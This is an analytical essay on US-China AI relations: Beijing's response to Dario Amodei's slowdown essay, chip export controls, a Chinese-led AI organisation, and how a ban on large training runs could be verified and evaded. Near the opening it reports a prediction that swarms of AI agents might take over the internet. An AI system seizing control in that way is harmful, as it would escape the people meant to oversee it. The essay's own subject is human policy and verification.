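The Chinese government's most direct response to a call for slowing AI came ten days before the Washington summit was due. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing for a global slowdown. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that global pacing would "require cooperation with China".

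In the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The essay appeared days after the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, an accusation China's commerce ministry had called groundless.

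Trump was the first to respond, and on Sunday he played down calls for his administration to slow AI. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins."

In an editorial the same day, the *Global Times* conceded that the essay might look concerned with global security but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China". On Monday the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". As Stan notes, the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The president had just dismissed the essay's main proposal.

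The *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

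If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in comments to the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### Slowing down, or slowing down on American terms?

Beijing mostly objected to the terms. The commerce ministry, the editorial and Xiang all attacked the chip restrictions or the American lead, but in the quoted remarks none of them rejected a slower pace for both countries. Within two weeks, Beijing had also agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. On 23 October, Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

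Xiao is a Chinese critic of Amodei, but she still wants an agreement. In an article published the same month by CISS, her research centre at Tsinghua, she saw encouraging signs that the two countries were coming to agree that AI safety is important. In May she had recommended exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises, but called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported sharing incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined.

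However, Beijing has not said on what terms it would slow down. If Chinese leaders wanted a mutual slowdown but disliked Amodei's conditions, they could have proposed others, such as equal limits on training or an end to the chip restrictions. No such offer is public. "Fearmongering" is an odd word for a complaint about chips alone, which suggests that the ministry also objected to Amodei's account of the danger. *Qiushi* warned of threats to human survival two months later, so the ministry would find it harder to use that word now.

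Beijing therefore rejected Amodei's terms and left the question of slowing down unanswered. His terms would have been hard for any Chinese government to accept, because they asked China to cooperate in a slowdown that was partly meant to keep it behind. They make sense from Amodei's side, because he thinks the United States can safely slow down only while it leads, and the chip restrictions help protect that lead. The United States would have to propose limits that applied equally to both countries to find out what Beijing thinks about slowing down, and Trump has shown no interest in that.

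### What export controls restrict

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. It later tightened the performance limits, after Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit under them, and extended the controls to the fast memory that AI processors need. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines from China since 2019.

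The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. That summer it let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. In July, Quartz (2026) still described restrictions on only "some" advanced AI chips destined for China.

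The United States tightened the limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, according to BigGo. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed "fresh US curbs on AI chips" among the threats to better relations. The new rule on renting chips in overseas data centres, which sources said could delay Z.ai's next model, appears to be part of this tightening. Chinese companies that could not import a chip had often been able to rent one abroad, in countries such as Malaysia. Closing that route matters a great deal to companies like Moonshot, which relies on computing power abroad.

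American supporters of the chip controls say they keep a rival's army from getting better AI and give American companies time to work on safety. The Chinese government says they are an attempt to hold back its whole economy, since the chips that train a frontier model can also serve hospitals and factories. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because the controls slow military AI along with everything else that needs the same chips.

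China now restricts AI exports too. In July, its officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and by late October the government had introduced new export controls on AI. The US government, meanwhile, was considering whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 16 November, after the United States had signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

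MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to leave out export controls and stick to shared technical risks such as cyberattacks. That is good advice if the aim is to compare testing methods. Scholars at Fudan University expected the talks to include export controls, because the trade negotiators who now coordinate AI issues also handle those controls. The commerce ministry's account of the September session supports their view.

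An agreement to limit training would almost certainly have to cover chips, since the number of chips largely determines how much training a country can do. If both countries froze their frontier models now, the United States would keep its lead and most of the world's best chips, so China would have good reason to ask for something in return. The United States could, for example, sell more chips to Chinese data centres that accepted inspectors. China would get more computing power for ordinary uses, and the United States would know where the chips were. But if China later expelled the inspectors, it could keep the chips, which would remain useful for years. American officials would have to decide whether a few years of reliable information were worth that risk.

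### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China would rather negotiate about AI in a larger group. Premier Li Qiang proposed a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi launched it there a year later. Ratification followed in November 2026. China proposed it as a way to share technology, help poorer countries use AI, and coordinate rules and standards. China did not propose giving it the power to inspect laboratories or order a company to stop training.

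Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at the July conference where Xi launched the organisation. Many of them have good reason to join because they want cheap models, training for their engineers and a say in the rules. Cai had argued that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

None of this would do much to slow the development of frontier AI. A body without the United States cannot limit American models. Its members mostly want more access to AI, so they are unlikely to press China to build less of it. China also maintains that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, a position Guo repeated in September (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The new organisation can support the UN's work by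 writing technical standards. It could also let China settle its preferred rules with friendly countries before they reach the UN.

A limit that both countries could rely on would therefore have to come from a deal between them, perhaps with other countries joining later. Each would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

### How to verify a limit on training

Large training runs are easier to check than most kinds of software development, because they need many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose the two countries banned any training run above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in the California and New York laws. Verification could work like this:

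1. **Work out what a violation would take.** An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a large run might use 40% of that. Breaking the limit in 90 days would take about 325,000 of these chips. With cooling and other equipment, each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole site would draw about 455 megawatts, roughly as much as 370,000 American homes.
2. **Count the chips.** A handful of factories make the world's advanced AI processors, and only three companies make most of their fast memory. Each government would declare how many chips it had made, bought and scrapped, and inspectors would compare the declarations with factory and sales records.
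3. **Inspect the data centres.** Both countries would list every site with more than an agreed number of chips. Inspectors would visit at short notice, compare serial numbers with the list, and look at how the chips were connected. Training a large model usually needs much faster links between chips than answering users' questions does.
4. **Look for undeclared sites.** Satellites can see large buildings, cooling equipment, new power lines and waste heat. Records from power companies could reveal a supposed warehouse that used as much electricity as a small city.
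5. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors would need evidence that a declared site was not secretly training a forbidden model.

The last step is the hardest. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors could later catch a false record by repeating small parts of the calculation, without repeating the whole run or requiring the developer to publish the model. But the method depends on security features that the chips now in data centres were not designed to provide.

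Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American politicians had proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied it. If China suspects that an American chip can be used to spy on it, it will not accept data from that chip as proof of compliance, and Americans would have similar doubts about a Huawei chip. The two countries would probably have to design the monitoring equipment together and let each side take samples apart.

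### What inspectors would miss

Even a count made in good faith would miss some chips. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would supply more than two-fifths of the chips needed for the forbidden run. They are probably scattered among many owners, but a government that wanted to cheat could collect them. China's own chips are also hard to count, because outsiders know less about how many its factories produce.

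Export controls make this part of verification harder because they encourage smuggling and push China to build a separate chip industry. But they also leave China with fewer chips to cheat with, so removing the controls all at once would not necessarily make a treaty safer.

A developer could also cheat by using fewer chips for longer. With 20,000 H100s, roughly the computing power that DeepSeek reportedly has, a training run would take four years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Few would choose that, because better methods would make the model out of date before it was finished.

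The same progress in methods would weaken the treaty over time. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Negotiators would have to cut the limit at that rate to keep models from becoming more capable. After two years the limit would be about 10²⁶ operations, which 20,000 H100s could reach in a little over five months. Those chips would draw about 28 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. Inspectors could be fairly sure of finding a violation in the first year, but by the third they might easily miss one. A training limit is therefore much easier to verify for a short pause than for the long one that many safety researchers want.

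Inspectors would also have trouble recognizing newer kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time answering practice problems, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. A company could also improve a model by giving it more time to think, or by having thousands of copies write and test research code. Neither would count as a large training run, so a treaty that limited only training runs would leave room for some recursive self-improvement.

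### Could Beijing make its own companies comply?

A Chinese government that meant to keep a treaty would still have to enforce it on local officials and dozens of AI companies. A local official who had spent heavily on a data centre might not want to report it as a violation. The CAC's filing system does not cover models that companies use only internally, and a Chinese engineer who discovered a secret training run would have few safe ways to tell anyone.

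China's record on protecting the ozone layer suggests how enforcement could fail and how it could recover. China and other countries had agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and in 2019 an international team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Some Chinese factories had kept using the banned gas because it was cheap, and Beijing had failed to stop them. After the exposure, Beijing cracked down and emissions fell sharply.

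Beijing should find a few big data centres easier to police than many small foam factories. Its treatment of Alibaba and Ant also suggests that the largest companies would obey a clear order. But foreigners detected the gas by sampling air outside China, and a secret training run leaves no such trace, so they would depend much more on inspectors inside the country. China has accepted foreign inspectors before, including hundreds of visits under the treaty banning chemical weapons, though a chemical plant is less secret than a laboratory that trains models for the army.

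The more serious worry is that the Chinese government itself might cheat. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese attacks at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Beijing denied it, and the agreement had no inspectors to settle the dispute.

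China has reasons to doubt the United States too. US intelligence agencies and armed forces could run a secret AI project, and American companies would resist showing foreign inspectors their most valuable models. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a looser agreement could end with the next president. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Good verification would let China check whether the United States was keeping to an agreement, but would not stop it from leaving.
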